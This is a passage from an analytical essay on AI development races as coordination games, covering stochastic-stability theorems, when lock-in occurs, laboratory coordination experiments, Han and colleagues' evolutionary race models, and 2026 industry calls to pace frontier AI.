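In the running example, the standard formula for such processes gives the exact chance that the population settles on restraint. Suppose the shocks to the two actions are independent and have the same size σ, and a share *x* of the population restrains at the start. With σ = 1, the chance is *x*², which is 81% if 90% restrain at first and 25% if half do. With σ = ½, the chances are 98% and 11%. As the shocks shrink further, the chance approaches 100% from any starting share above two thirds and zero from any share below it. If the model included mutation,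 the same small shocks would lead to racing from every starting share.

These models describe very large populations, so they don't represent a handful of AI companies. But a few companies could lose the ability to restrain themselves in a similar way. If they all disbanded their safety teams and stopped delaying releases for further tests, none would have a working example left to copy.

### Which moves in an AI race are reversible

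An irreversible move doesn't always lead to an absorbing state. A company that has done something it can't undo may still be able to change its pace, and so may its rivals. Racing is absorbing only if no later choice can bring restraint back.

Pauses are the easiest moves to reverse, since a company can resume work whenever it likes, but their side effects may last longer. The 60-to-90-day wait that Dario Amodei proposed would use up much of a lead of only a few months, unless rivals waited too. It is uncertain whether a company could regain a lead lost this way, and a company that doubts it could will treat even a short pause as irreversible.

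Voluntary commitments are almost as easy to abandon. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). It could become harder to leave, because the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). A later government could still repeal a regulation, but that would take longer than breaking a promise.

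The accord is also probably not a move toward restraint, if restraint means developing AI more slowly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves. Companies could meet all of its requirements while developing AI as fast as they can.

States have not made restraint irreversible either. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI at a summit in New Delhi. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that it contained no concrete commitments. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the rejection of global governance among the subjects of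 a speech there by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Even a binding treaty might not be absorbing, since states can withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, is irreversible because the developer can't recall copies that other people have. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works and a magazine's staff worked out the mechanism and published it. But it is debatable whether publishing weights locks in a race. Publication helps developers who are behind, which may make the leaders less willing to slow down. This effect weakens as newer models overtake the published one. Any help the model gives to someone who wants to build a weapon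 may remain.

A decisive lead would end the race if no rival could ever catch up. People disagree about how long a lead in AI would last, because rivals can copy published methods, hire away staff, steal weights or, as in Root's model, turn to sabotage. It is also unclear which of the two equilibria a decisive lead would resemble, because a leader with nothing to fear from its rivals could keep racing or use its safety margin to slow down.

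A catastrophe that killed everyone, or destroyed the actors' ability to develop AI, would clearly be absorbing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Smaller disasters are harder to classify because, as noted in the previous section, a serious accident could be a way out of racing if it frightened every board and government into restraint.

### If lock-in comes late

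One can object that this list supports the long-run theorems more than it undermines them. The moves actors make every month, such as changing the length of a test or the date of a release, are mostly reversible. Decisive leads and global catastrophes probably require far more capable systems than today's. On this view, noise has time to act before anything locks in, and what locks in will probably be the equilibrium the theorems select.

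The objection is correct if the reversible phase is long enough. The two actors with logit errors from the previous section spend about 20 times as long racing as restraining in the long run. Suppose they can change course freely until a fixed date, when whatever they are doing becomes permanent. The table shows the chance that both are restraining on that date.

| Decisions by each actor before lock-in | Starting in restraint | Starting in racing |
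|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 1% |
| 10 | 61% | 2% |
| 36 | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% |

When each actor makes 100 decisions, the two columns agree, so the long-run shares are a good guide to which behaviour becomes permanent. With 36 decisions each, the top of the estimated range, initial restraint is still about four times as likely to survive as those shares suggest. With ten or fewer, it probably survives, even though long-run selection favours racing.

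Lock-in could also come at random rather than on a known date. Suppose that, at each revision, there is the same small chance that the two actors get locked into their current equilibrium. If this chance is 1 in 10,000, they end in racing about 95% of the time, whether they start in restraint or in racing. If it is 1 in 50, they end in racing 53% of the time when they start in restraint and 97% when they start in racing.

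When lock-in is rare compared with switching, the two equilibria can differ in how easily they lock in, and the odds become

(time in racing / time in restraint) × (lock-in rate in racing / lock-in rate in restraint).

The theorems concern only the first factor. For these two actors, it favours racing by about 20 to one, so restraint has the better odds only if a revision is more than 20 times as likely to lock in restraint when both are restrained as it is to lock in racing when both are racing. If only one equilibrium can lock in, play eventually ends there, even if the first factor favours the other by a million to one.

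The lock-in rates for racing and restraint are unknown for AI, but the rate for racing seems likely to be higher. A single company or state might achieve a decisive lead or cause a catastrophe, while permanent restraint would need several actors to agree and a means of holding them to the agreement, which they have not yet built. This reasoning would apply equally if restraint were risk dominant.

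## How the starting point settles the outcome

If a race ends before errors or irreversible steps have moved the actors, it ends in the equilibrium whose basin of attraction it started in. The long-run theorems leave out this history dependence.

Suppose ten companies have the payoffs of the running example and switch to whichever action earned more. Restraint takes over if at least eight of them restrain at first. If each company independently has a 70% chance of starting out restrained, there is a 38% chance that at least eight do. That rises to 68% if each company's chance is 80%, and to 93% if it is 90%. A modest change in companies' initial inclinations can therefore decide the outcome.

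Payoffs still matter because they determine how many companies must start out restrained for restraint to prevail. If the value of mutual restraint rises from 4 to 6, five are enough, and restraint has a 95% chance of prevailing when each company has a 70% chance of starting out restrained.

### Keyboards and competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur's 1989 article on competing technologies models buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, but both kinds benefit more from a technology that has more users. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even buyers who would have preferred the other choose it, and it takes the rest of the market. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning. If a lead of three users is enough to win and the first two buyers happen to prefer A, A's chance rises to five in six. Arthur's buyers never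 revise their choices, so later errors can't undo the effects of early luck.

Paul David made the best-known historical case that the starting point can settle the outcome in his 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout of the early machines, employers bought machines that typists could use, and the layout survived long after its original mechanical purpose had gone. David thought the later Dvorak layout was better and cited US Navy trials in which retraining typists paid for itself within days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990, arguing that the Navy trials were badly controlled and citing a 1956 government study that found no case for retraining.

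The dispute is about whether the world got stuck with an inferior keyboard. History could have determined which layout won even if both were equally good. But the keyboard market developed only once, so nobody can check how often a different start would have led to a different layout. In laboratory experiments, researchers can run the same game many times.

### Seven levels of effort

van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly choose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives each student's payoff per round in dollars as

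0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. A student who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. This is a weakest-link game with seven actions instead of two.

*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that 31% of the students chose effort level 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1. Within ten rounds, 72% had dropped to 1. The experimenters then made effort free, and 84% of the students chose 7 immediately. Although the students then coordinated almost perfectly for several rounds, effort collapsed again when the experimenters restored the cost, and 84% were down to 1 within five rounds.

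Some of the same students then played in pairs. In pairs that stayed together, 90% of the students reached 7 within seven rounds, although they had just been through two collapses. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend.

The belief threshold helps explain the effect of group size. A student choosing between 7 and 1 earns $0.60 more by choosing 7 if everyone else does too, and $0.60 less if anyone chooses 1. With one partner, 7 is the better choice if the partner is at least 50% likely to choose it. With 15 others, the student needs a 50% chance that all 15 will choose 7, which requires about 95% confidence in each of them.

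In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), the same three researchers made payoffs depend on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Students played in groups of nine, and each earned the most by matching the median. In the main version, a higher median paid everyone more. All 12 groups across three versions of the game ended at their first-round median, and all six groups in the main version ended below the level that paid the most.

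The starting point largely determines the result in the median game, but almost any start leads to the bottom in the large minimum game. This is because one careless or fearful student can lower the minimum but can't move the median once everyone else agrees on it. An AI race resembles the minimum game if a single racer makes everyone else's restraint pointless. It is more like the median game if restraint can survive one or two defectors.

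Al-Ubaydli offers another explanation for such persistence. If some groups contain more cautious people, their caution may produce both a low first round and a low last round. These groups would keep returning to the same outcome even after a fresh start, so their history would not be the cause. Crawford also suspects that the 12 groups overstate the influence of history. In a statistical model fitted to the experiments, the first-round median explains between 46% and 81% of the variation in final medians, depending on the version.

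### Why learning stops the noise

In Crawford's model, each player moves part of the way toward the last minimum or median and adds a random shock, which represents uncertainty about what the others will do. The 1993 theorems assume that these shocks stay equally large forever, but Crawford lets them shrink as players learn to predict one another. If they shrink fast enough, play settles on one equilibrium with probability one and never leaves it, because the shocks that would have moved it away have died out. Play therefore has no long-run distribution to approach.

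The shocks can still push play a long way before they fade. Crawford approximates the expected final effort as

α + *βμS*,

where α is the average first effort, β is the share of the gap to the last result that players close each round, and *S* is the accumulated spread of their choices. The factor μ depends on what determines payoffs. It is zero for the median, and −1.74 for the minimum of 15 players, because the lowest of 15 draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.74. In the large minimum game, α was 5.45, β was 0.25 and *S* was probably at least 10, which gives a final effort of no more than about 1.1. In the main median game there is no such drift, so expected effort stays near its starting value of 4.75.

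Crawford also works out which outcomes the long-run theorems select in these games. In the large minimum game they select the lowest effort, which is roughly what the students reached. In the median games every effort level is played a positive share of the time, so the theorems don't help predict where a group will end up. The match in the minimum game does little to support applying the theorems to a short race, because the students reached low effort within ten rounds through large early disagreements, whereas the theorems rely on rare errors over an endless run.

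Crawford says the noise would persist if each period brought new uncertainty or if players kept entering and leaving. An AI race may well meet the first condition, since each generation of models can change what a lead seems to be worth. It partly meets the second when companies replace their leaders or voters replace a government. Lock-in through learning could therefore be weaker among AI developers than among students. But even persistent noise takes time to erase the effect of the starting point, and 36 decisions or fewer may not be enough.

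### Groups of three and players on a circle

The students in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments played either in pairs or in groups much larger than the handful of actors in an AI race. The 1998 experiment in *Coordination and local interaction*, which compared fixed groups with circles, used groups of three. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* (Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser, 2000) reports that experiment in more detail, along with several variants.

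In the underlying two-player game, both players get 90 if they choose the risky action, but a player who chooses it alone gets 10. The safe action pays 80 if the other player is also safe and 60 if not. The risky action has the higher expected payoff only if the other player's chance of choosing it is above 7/10, so the safe equilibrium is clearly risk dominant, although the risky one is payoff dominant. Each student played with two others for 20 rounds and received the lower of the two payoffs. There were eight groups of three, in which all the students played with one another, and eight circles of eight, in which each student played only with the neighbour on either side.

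Seven of the eight groups of three reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium within a few rounds, and six of them stayed there. All eight circles reached the risk-dominant equilibrium, after about 11 rounds on average. Berninghaus and colleagues say in their introduction that all eight were still there at the end, but their detailed results show four.

First-round choices don't explain this contrast. In the first round, 29% of the students in groups of three and 47% of those on circles chose the safe action, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over all 20 rounds, the shares were 15% in groups of three and 75% on circles.

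Short-sighted best replies don't explain the success of the groups of three either. Under that rule, a group reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium only if all three members choose the risky action at the start, because one safe choice makes safety the best reply for the other two. Seven of the 24 students chose the safe action in the first round, so at most five groups can have started with three risky choices. At least two groups must have recovered from a start that included a safe choice. Students in these groups often stayed with the risky action when it was not their best reply. After one partner had chosen the safe action and the other the risky one, they chose the safe action only 29% of the time, compared with 64% on the circles.

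This patience makes the basin of attraction a poor guide to very small groups whose members all watch one another. Patience may have been worthwhile for students who knew that many rounds remained. Berninghaus and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which longer games made the payoff-dominant outcome more likely, and in their own data, students on circles moved closer to best replies in the second half. Companies that expect a short race would have less reason to wait for a rival to change its strategy.

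The payoff rule also mattered. When students on a circle received the average of their two payoffs instead of the lower one, five of the eight circles reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium early, and four of them stayed there. Experience can also help players reach that equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced subjects coordinated on it, and the way subjects reacted to deviations cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant equilibrium.

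### The errors people actually make

Assuming logit rather than uniform errors can reverse a long-run prediction, so it matters which kind people make. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found that 96% of decisions in a network experiment were short-sighted best replies. Deviations were less common when they reduced the player's payoff more, as the logit rule predicts.

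Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, reached a different conclusion. They ran 12 sessions of 200 rounds, with 20 students per session split into two groups that preferred different conventions. About 92% of choices were best replies. Deviations were less common when the best reply had a higher payoff, but the payoff from deviating had no consistent effect, so the logit rule did not fit. Deviations also became rarer over time, which supports Crawford's view that noise fades.

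The deviations were also not independent. A student who had deviated in one round deviated again in the next about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for students who had not. Some students explained afterwards that they meant to signal their unhappiness with the current convention. These deliberate attempts to move the group came mostly from the camp that disliked the convention. If AI companies behave similarly, the company most likely to depart from an equilibrium is the one that gains least from it, and it will probably try more than once.

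The sessions also give reason not to treat lock-in as permanent. Play left a basin of attraction between five and 27 times per session, or once every seven to 40 rounds. Leaving is easier in Lim and Neary's game than in the running example because their game has a third equilibrium, in which each camp follows its own convention. Nearly all moves between the other two equilibria passed through it.

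### From students to companies and states

Of the experiments' features, the number of rounds best matches an AI race. Most of the experiments lasted between five and 20 rounds, close to the four to 36 decisions a company might make before the race ends. This alone makes them a better guide to a short race than a theorem about endlessly repeated games.

Van Huyck and colleagues' students could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, so their stakes were far smaller than those in an AI race. Multiplying every payoff by a billion would leave the belief threshold and the basins unchanged, so large stakes alone don't make the results irrelevant. But they could make players more careful, which would reduce errors, or less willing to risk being the only one to hold back.

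Students also knew the payoffs and learned the group's result after every round. Companies and governments disagree about the payoffs and often find out late, or never, how fast a rival is moving, so they may take much longer to learn what to expect of one another.

Most of the experiments banned communication, whereas AI executives often talk to one another and to the public. Talk may help, but less than it would in some laboratory games. In Berninghaus and colleagues' game, a player who intends to be safe earns more if the other player is safe too (80 instead of 60), and so has no reason to lure the other into the risky action. But in the running example, a company that intends to race has a reason to mislead its rival.

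Finally, a student can change course in seconds, while a company has to persuade its board, investors and staff, and a state has to pass laws. This inertia strengthens the influence of the starting point. But companies and states know who their rivals are and will keep dealing with them, like the fixed pairs and groups of three that succeeded.

### Where the AI race starts

The AI race probably began in the racing basin. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. Actors under such pressure are unlikely to be two-thirds sure that the others will hold back.

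In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Anthropic introduced a new model two months after Amodei, its chief executive, had called for a slower pace. The release did not contradict the essay, because pacing in Amodei's sense does not mean halting training or technical progress. But it shows how hard it would be for a rival to tell pacing from racing by watching releases.

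The main evidence that expectations have since changed is the July statement, whose public signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines and a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters in a stag hunt because a company that wants to hold back will still race if it believes that no other company wants to.

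After Amodei's September essay, leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies joined the call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). By December 2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had titled a section of *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". Some action has followed. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that outside evaluators with employee-like access have begun work at Anthropic, and that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

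These statements are better evidence of what the companies want than of what they expect. Wanting everyone to slow down is compatible with a stag hunt, but also with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would call for mutual restraint and then race. Of the three steps in Amodei's first essay, Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting the evaluators, which makes its conduct easier to verify but doesn't slow it down. The other two depend on other companies and governments. The second essay reports further voluntary measures but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The race is most plausibly still in the racing basin, though more companies may now know that their rivals would also prefer to leave it.

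### Signs that beliefs have crossed the threshold

How much a rival's statement should change a company's beliefs depends on how much more likely a rival that will restrain itself is to make it than one that will race. Suppose a company thinks a rival is 20% likely to restrain itself. To reach the two-thirds threshold, the odds of restraint must rise from 1:4 to 2:1, so the company needs evidence that is eight times as likely if the rival will restrain itself as if it will race.

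A public call for pacing falls far short of this. If every future restrainer would make such a call, and 80% of future racers would too, hearing one raises the probability that the rival will show restraint from 20% to only 24%. If the rival instead holds back a finished model for three months at a visible loss, and 80% of restrainers but only 5% of racers would do so, the probability rises to 80%, which is enough. The requirement is stricter with more rivals. In a weakest-link game, each actor must be about 82% sure of each rival's restraint when there are three actors, and about 90% sure when there are five.

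The most useful evidence would therefore be sacrifices that make sense for a company only if others also hold back. A company might delay a model that is ready, leave computing capacity idle, or limit how much its models help to build their successors, and let outside evaluators confirm it. Its spending plans would also be informative, because a company that expects general restraint has less reason to order chips for an all-out race two years ahead. Surveys could help if they included questions about what staff expect rival companies to do, not just what staff would like to happen.

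Some slowdowns would prove little. A company may fall behind schedule because training failed or chips arrived late. If a law punishes racing, compliance shows that the payoffs have changed. Companies might speed up again as soon as the law lapsed, just as the students cut their effort once effort carried a penalty again.

The other companies' reaction to a breach would be especially informative. If one company sped up and the others kept to their slower pace for another round, they would be giving up an immediate gain because they expected the first company to slow down again. The students in groups of three did the same when one partner played safe.

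## Evolutionary models of AI races under the same checks

Some researchers have built evolutionary models of AI races and drawn policy advice from them. Most of these models derive from the one Han, Pereira and colleagues designed in *To regulate or not* (2019) to find out when a race needs regulation.

### How the model works

Two developers race for supremacy in some area of AI. A safe developer pays for precautions and needs *W* rounds to finish. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves *s* times as fast, so it needs *W*/*s* rounds. In each round, the two split a small benefit from their intermediate products in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize *B*, and developers who finish together split it. A developer who is unsafe throughout has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it is unsafe half the time, the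 probability is *p*/2.

In the standard example, *B* is 10,000 and *s* is 1.5. A short race has 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, while the benefit from a round's products is 4. A developer's average payoff per round, leaving out the smaller amounts, is as follows.

| | The other is safe | The other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 150(1 − *p*) | 75(1 − *p*) |

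An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets the whole prize in two thirds of the time, so it earns 150 per round if no disaster happens.

This race takes place within a population of 100 developers, who race against one another in pairs. Some always choose safety and others never do. A third group is conditionally safe, starting with safety and then copying whatever the rival did in the previous round. Now and then a developer compares its average payoff with that of another developer chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability

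1 / (1 + *e*^(−β × difference)),

where the difference is how much more the other earns. With β = 0.1, a developer copies someone who earns 20 more 88% of the time, and someone who earns 20 less 12% of the time. Very rarely, a developer also tries a strategy at random.

### Fixation probability and risk dominance

Suppose everyone is unsafe and one developer tries safety. Copying will eventually either spread safety to everyone or eliminate it. The fixation probability of safety is the chance that it spreads to everyone without further experiments. If payoffs had no influence on copying, this chance would be 1 in 100, because each of the 100 developers would be equally likely to end up as the one everybody had copied. With payoffs, it is

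1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β[*g*(1) + … + *g*(*i*)])),

where the sum runs over *i* from 1 to *Z* − 1, *Z* is the number of developers, and *g*(*j*) is how much more the new strategy earns than the old one when *j* developers use it. A new strategy that earns less until many developers have adopted it therefore has a very small chance of taking over.

Han and colleagues call one strategy risk-dominant against another if it is more likely to take over a population playing the other than the other way round. In a large population, safety is risk-dominant if *a* + *b* > *c* + *d*, in the running example's notation. This condition is equivalent to a belief threshold below one half, so in a stag hunt their definition agrees with Harsanyi and Selten's. But Han and colleagues' definition also applies to games with only one equilibrium, where there is no choice between equilibria.

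### Three regions and four games

Developers as a group do better when everyone is safe than when everyone is unsafe if 50 > 75(1 − *p*), or in general if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. Safety is risk-dominant if 50 > 225(1 − *p*), or in general if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide short races into three regions.

- When *p* is above 0.78, copying favours safety, which is also better for the developers as a group.
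- When *p* is between 0.33 and 0.78, copying favours unsafe development although safety would be better for the group. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed here.
- When *p* is below 0.33, copying favours unsafe development, and the group earns more that way too.

The middle region contains two different games, divided at *p* = 1 − 1/(2*s*), or about 0.67. Below that value, 150(1 − *p*) > 50, so a developer facing a safe rival gains by being unsafe, and unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does.

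| Disaster probability (*s* = 1.5) | Game | Better for the group | Favoured by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Deadlock | Unsafe | Unsafe, the only equilibrium |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Safe | Unsafe, the only equilibrium |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Stag hunt | Safe | Unsafe, which is risk-dominant |
| Above 0.78 | Stag hunt | Safe | Safe, which is risk-dominant |

The prisoner's dilemma takes up three quarters of the middle region, whatever the value of *s*. In that part, the case for regulation rests on an ordinary conflict between private and common interest, and evolutionary selection adds nothing to it. The four-step inference from the first section applies only in the remaining quarter. At *p* = 0.7, for instance, a developer needs to be 82% sure that its rival will be safe for safety to be worthwhile.

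Adding conditionally safe developers doesn't change the limits in short races. By the time such a developer responds to an unsafe rival, it is already behind, and the rival wins the prize.

The results change in very long races, where the prize is so distant that the benefits of each round matter more. If nobody detects unsafe conduct, conditional safety is risk-dominant against unsafe development when *p* is above 0.25, but developers would earn more if they were all unsafe until *p* reaches 0.5. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking between those two values.

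### What later versions changed

A follow-up paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, models safe developers who can slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research, but who also slow themselves down by doing so. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both developers from finishing, safety with punishment becomes risk-dominant throughout the middle region. However, punishment can suppress risky development even when taking the risk would have been better for the group. Safe developers can avoid this problem by rewarding one another with extra speed instead.

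Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, replaced the evenly mixed population with networks of up to 1,024 developers. On a square lattice, where everyone has the same number of rivals, the results hardly changed. In scale-free networks, where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe development became much less common. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry through a few of its members. If five companies all compete with one another, each has four rivals, so this difference in the number of connections can't arise.

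*Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023), a summary of this research, recommends letting companies choose whether to sign binding safety agreements and punishing only those that sign and then break them. Not penalizing companies that decline to sign avoids restricting development where the risk is low.

### Five developers instead of a hundred

Han describes the 100 members of the population as development teams, such as companies or nations. A reasonable count of the actors who could change the outcome of the current race is two to five, so it matters whether the limits hold for populations that small.

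Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, show that in a wide class of copying processes the more common strategy depends on the same population-size condition that Kandori, Mailath and Rob derived. With the payoffs above, safety is favoured if

*p* > 1 − (*Z* − 2) / [*s*(3*Z* − 2)].

With 100 developers the limit is 0.78, as before. It rises to 0.85 with five developers, 0.87 with four and 0.90 with three. With two developers, no disaster probability below 1 is high enough, because an unsafe developer always earns more than a safe rival.

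These figures assume that developers race in pairs. In an extension by Han and colleagues, five teams from a large population compete in each race, and safety is favoured only when *p* exceeds 0.94. One unsafe team is enough to deprive all the safe teams of the prize, and a larger race is more likely to include an unsafe team.

If the same five developers make up both the race and the population, copying favours unsafe development at practically any *p* below 1. Suppose *p* is 0.95 and all five are safe, each earning 20 per round. If one switches to unsafe development, its expected earnings fall to 7.5, but the other four's fall to almost nothing. It is now the most successful developer, so the others copy it. A company that considered its own interests would not make the first switch, and it would not copy the unsafe developer merely because that developer earned more than the others.

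This makes the meaning of imitation uncertain. A manager who can't work out the best strategy in a field of a hundred firms can sensibly copy the successful ones. When there are only five, each company affects what the others earn, so a rival may be earning more only by taking earnings from the rest. To compare strategies, companies also need to know how much safety and speed each earn over a complete race, and they see a rival's releases long before they see that result.

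### How many races selection takes

The table gives fixation probabilities for pairwise races, calculated with the payoffs above and β = 0.1. At *p* = 0.7, unsafe development is risk-dominant. At *p* = 0.85, selection favours safety in both populations, though only slightly among five developers.

| | 100 developers | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.7, one unsafe developer among safe ones | 1 in 700 | 63% |
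| *p* = 0.7, one safe developer among unsafe ones | 1 in 10⁴² | 1 in 2,000 |
| *p* = 0.85, one unsafe developer among safe ones | 1 in 10⁴² | 5% |
| *p* = 0.85, one safe developer among unsafe ones | 1 in 330 million | 6% |

If all 100 developers are safe at *p* = 0.7, it takes about 700 experiments with unsafe development before one spreads to everyone. If each developer experiments in one of every hundred revisions, this takes about 700 revisions per developer. With five developers, it takes only 1.6 experiments on average, or about 32 revisions per developer, and the spread then takes about five more revisions per developer.

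That figure is not directly comparable with the four to 36 decisions a company might make before the race ends. The payoffs in this model are averages over a whole race, including the prize. Taken literally, this means a developer can learn from another's success only after somebody has won, so five developers would have to complete about 32 races for AI supremacy before unsafe development took hold.

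The underlying mathematics supports the same warning about large populations. In *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012) calculated how long a population takes to come close to its long-run behaviour. In a coordination game with two stable outcomes, this time grows exponentially with population size. It also grows with the strength of selection, meaning how strongly copying responds to payoffs. However, *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) explains that stronger selection makes it rarer for a single newcomer to take over but speeds up the takeovers that do happen. An analyst who sees how quickly a strategy spreads in a simulation could therefore badly underestimate how long it takes to start spreading.

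The row for safe newcomers at *p* = 0.85 matters most for policy. Han and colleagues say regulation has no effect in the region where copying favours safety, although encouragement might help developers become safe sooner. But if all 100 developers start out unsafe at *p* = 0.85, individual developers would have to try safety about 330 million times, one after another, before it caught on. Both equilibria are stable, so a race that starts in the unsafe one could stay there until it ends. A regulator who read the map as a forecast would not intervene in such a race, even though a temporary rule might be enough to move it to safety permanently.

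### Errors, disasters and the next race

The model passes one check more easily than the 1993 theorems do. Antal and colleagues prove that the condition that determines which strategy is more common holds at any mutation rate and any strength of selection, so experiments needn't be vanishingly rare. One experiment, rather than several simultaneous errors, can also be enough to leave an equilibrium, because developers sometimes copy a less successful strategy and may do so several times in a row.

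The proof assumes that experiments toward safety are as common as experiments toward unsafe development. This symmetry may fail for AI companies, whose boards must explain a slowdown sooner than a speedup. The proof also assumes that developers are identical apart from their strategies, so it doesn't cover races in which the leader and the laggard have different things to lose.

No outcome in the model is final. A developer who suffers a disaster earns zero but then takes part in further races, and so does the winner of the prize. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a disaster hits the safe rival as well, and found that the limits for short races stay the same, because a safe developer who has lost the race has almost no earnings left to lose. In this version, a disaster can take away only developers' earnings from the race. Modeling a catastrophe that ended AI development,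 or killed people outside the industry, would require different payoffs and an absorbing state.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the route to a goal such as artificial general intelligence as a single race, although it may require solving several problems on different timescales. They also acknowledge leaving out the possibility that detected misconduct delays everyone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most existing models assume the winner takes all. It argues that labs could make competition less intense than a race by sharing safety testing or committing to share extraordinary profits.

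### A map of incentives

The best defence of these models is that they were meant to show which behaviour incentives favour, not to forecast one race. Han and colleagues describe theirs as a baseline for thinking about when a race might need regulation, built because data on such races don't exist. On this view, the population of 100 is a simplification, like an economist's model of a market with many identical firms. A policymaker can learn from it that a larger speed advantage keeps unsafe development profitable at higher risks of disaster, without believing that hundreds of races will take place.

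This defence succeeds for a large part of the map. The limit at 1 − 1/*s* comes from comparing what developers earn when all are safe with what they earn when all are unsafe. The limit at 1 − 1/(2*s*) determines when a developer facing a safe rival earns more by being unsafe. Both limits follow from the payoffs of a single race and don't depend on the population size, the errors or the time available. Anyone who accepts those payoffs has a good argument for regulating the range between the two limits.

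The limit at 1 − 1/(3*s*) is different because the game is a stag hunt on both sides of it, so either outcome is stable. A policymaker can use this limit to see which equilibrium is harder to leave in a large population. For a one-time race, that is relevant to how robust an equilibrium is, but it doesn't establish which equilibrium the developers will be in. Using the map also requires values for *s* and *p*. Han acknowledges that data on risk are usually missing early in a technology's development, when regulation would have to begin.

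### People in a one-time race

The long-run prediction can be compared with an experiment in which each person ran a race only once. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round, for an average of nine. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half.

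The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Winners, but not losers, could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment.

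Suppose first that each player is either always safe or always unsafe, and let *r* be the maximum risk. The expected payoffs over the whole race are as follows.

| | The other is safe | The other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Unsafe** | 121.6(1 − *r*) | 68(1 − *r*) |

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that all-safe and all-unsafe play are both equilibria when *r* is between 0.515 and 0.921. Safe play is risk-dominant if 59 + 5.4 > 189.6(1 − *r*), which holds when *r* is above about 0.66. Under the long-run theorems, selection therefore favours unsafe play in the 60% treatment and safe play in the 90% treatment.

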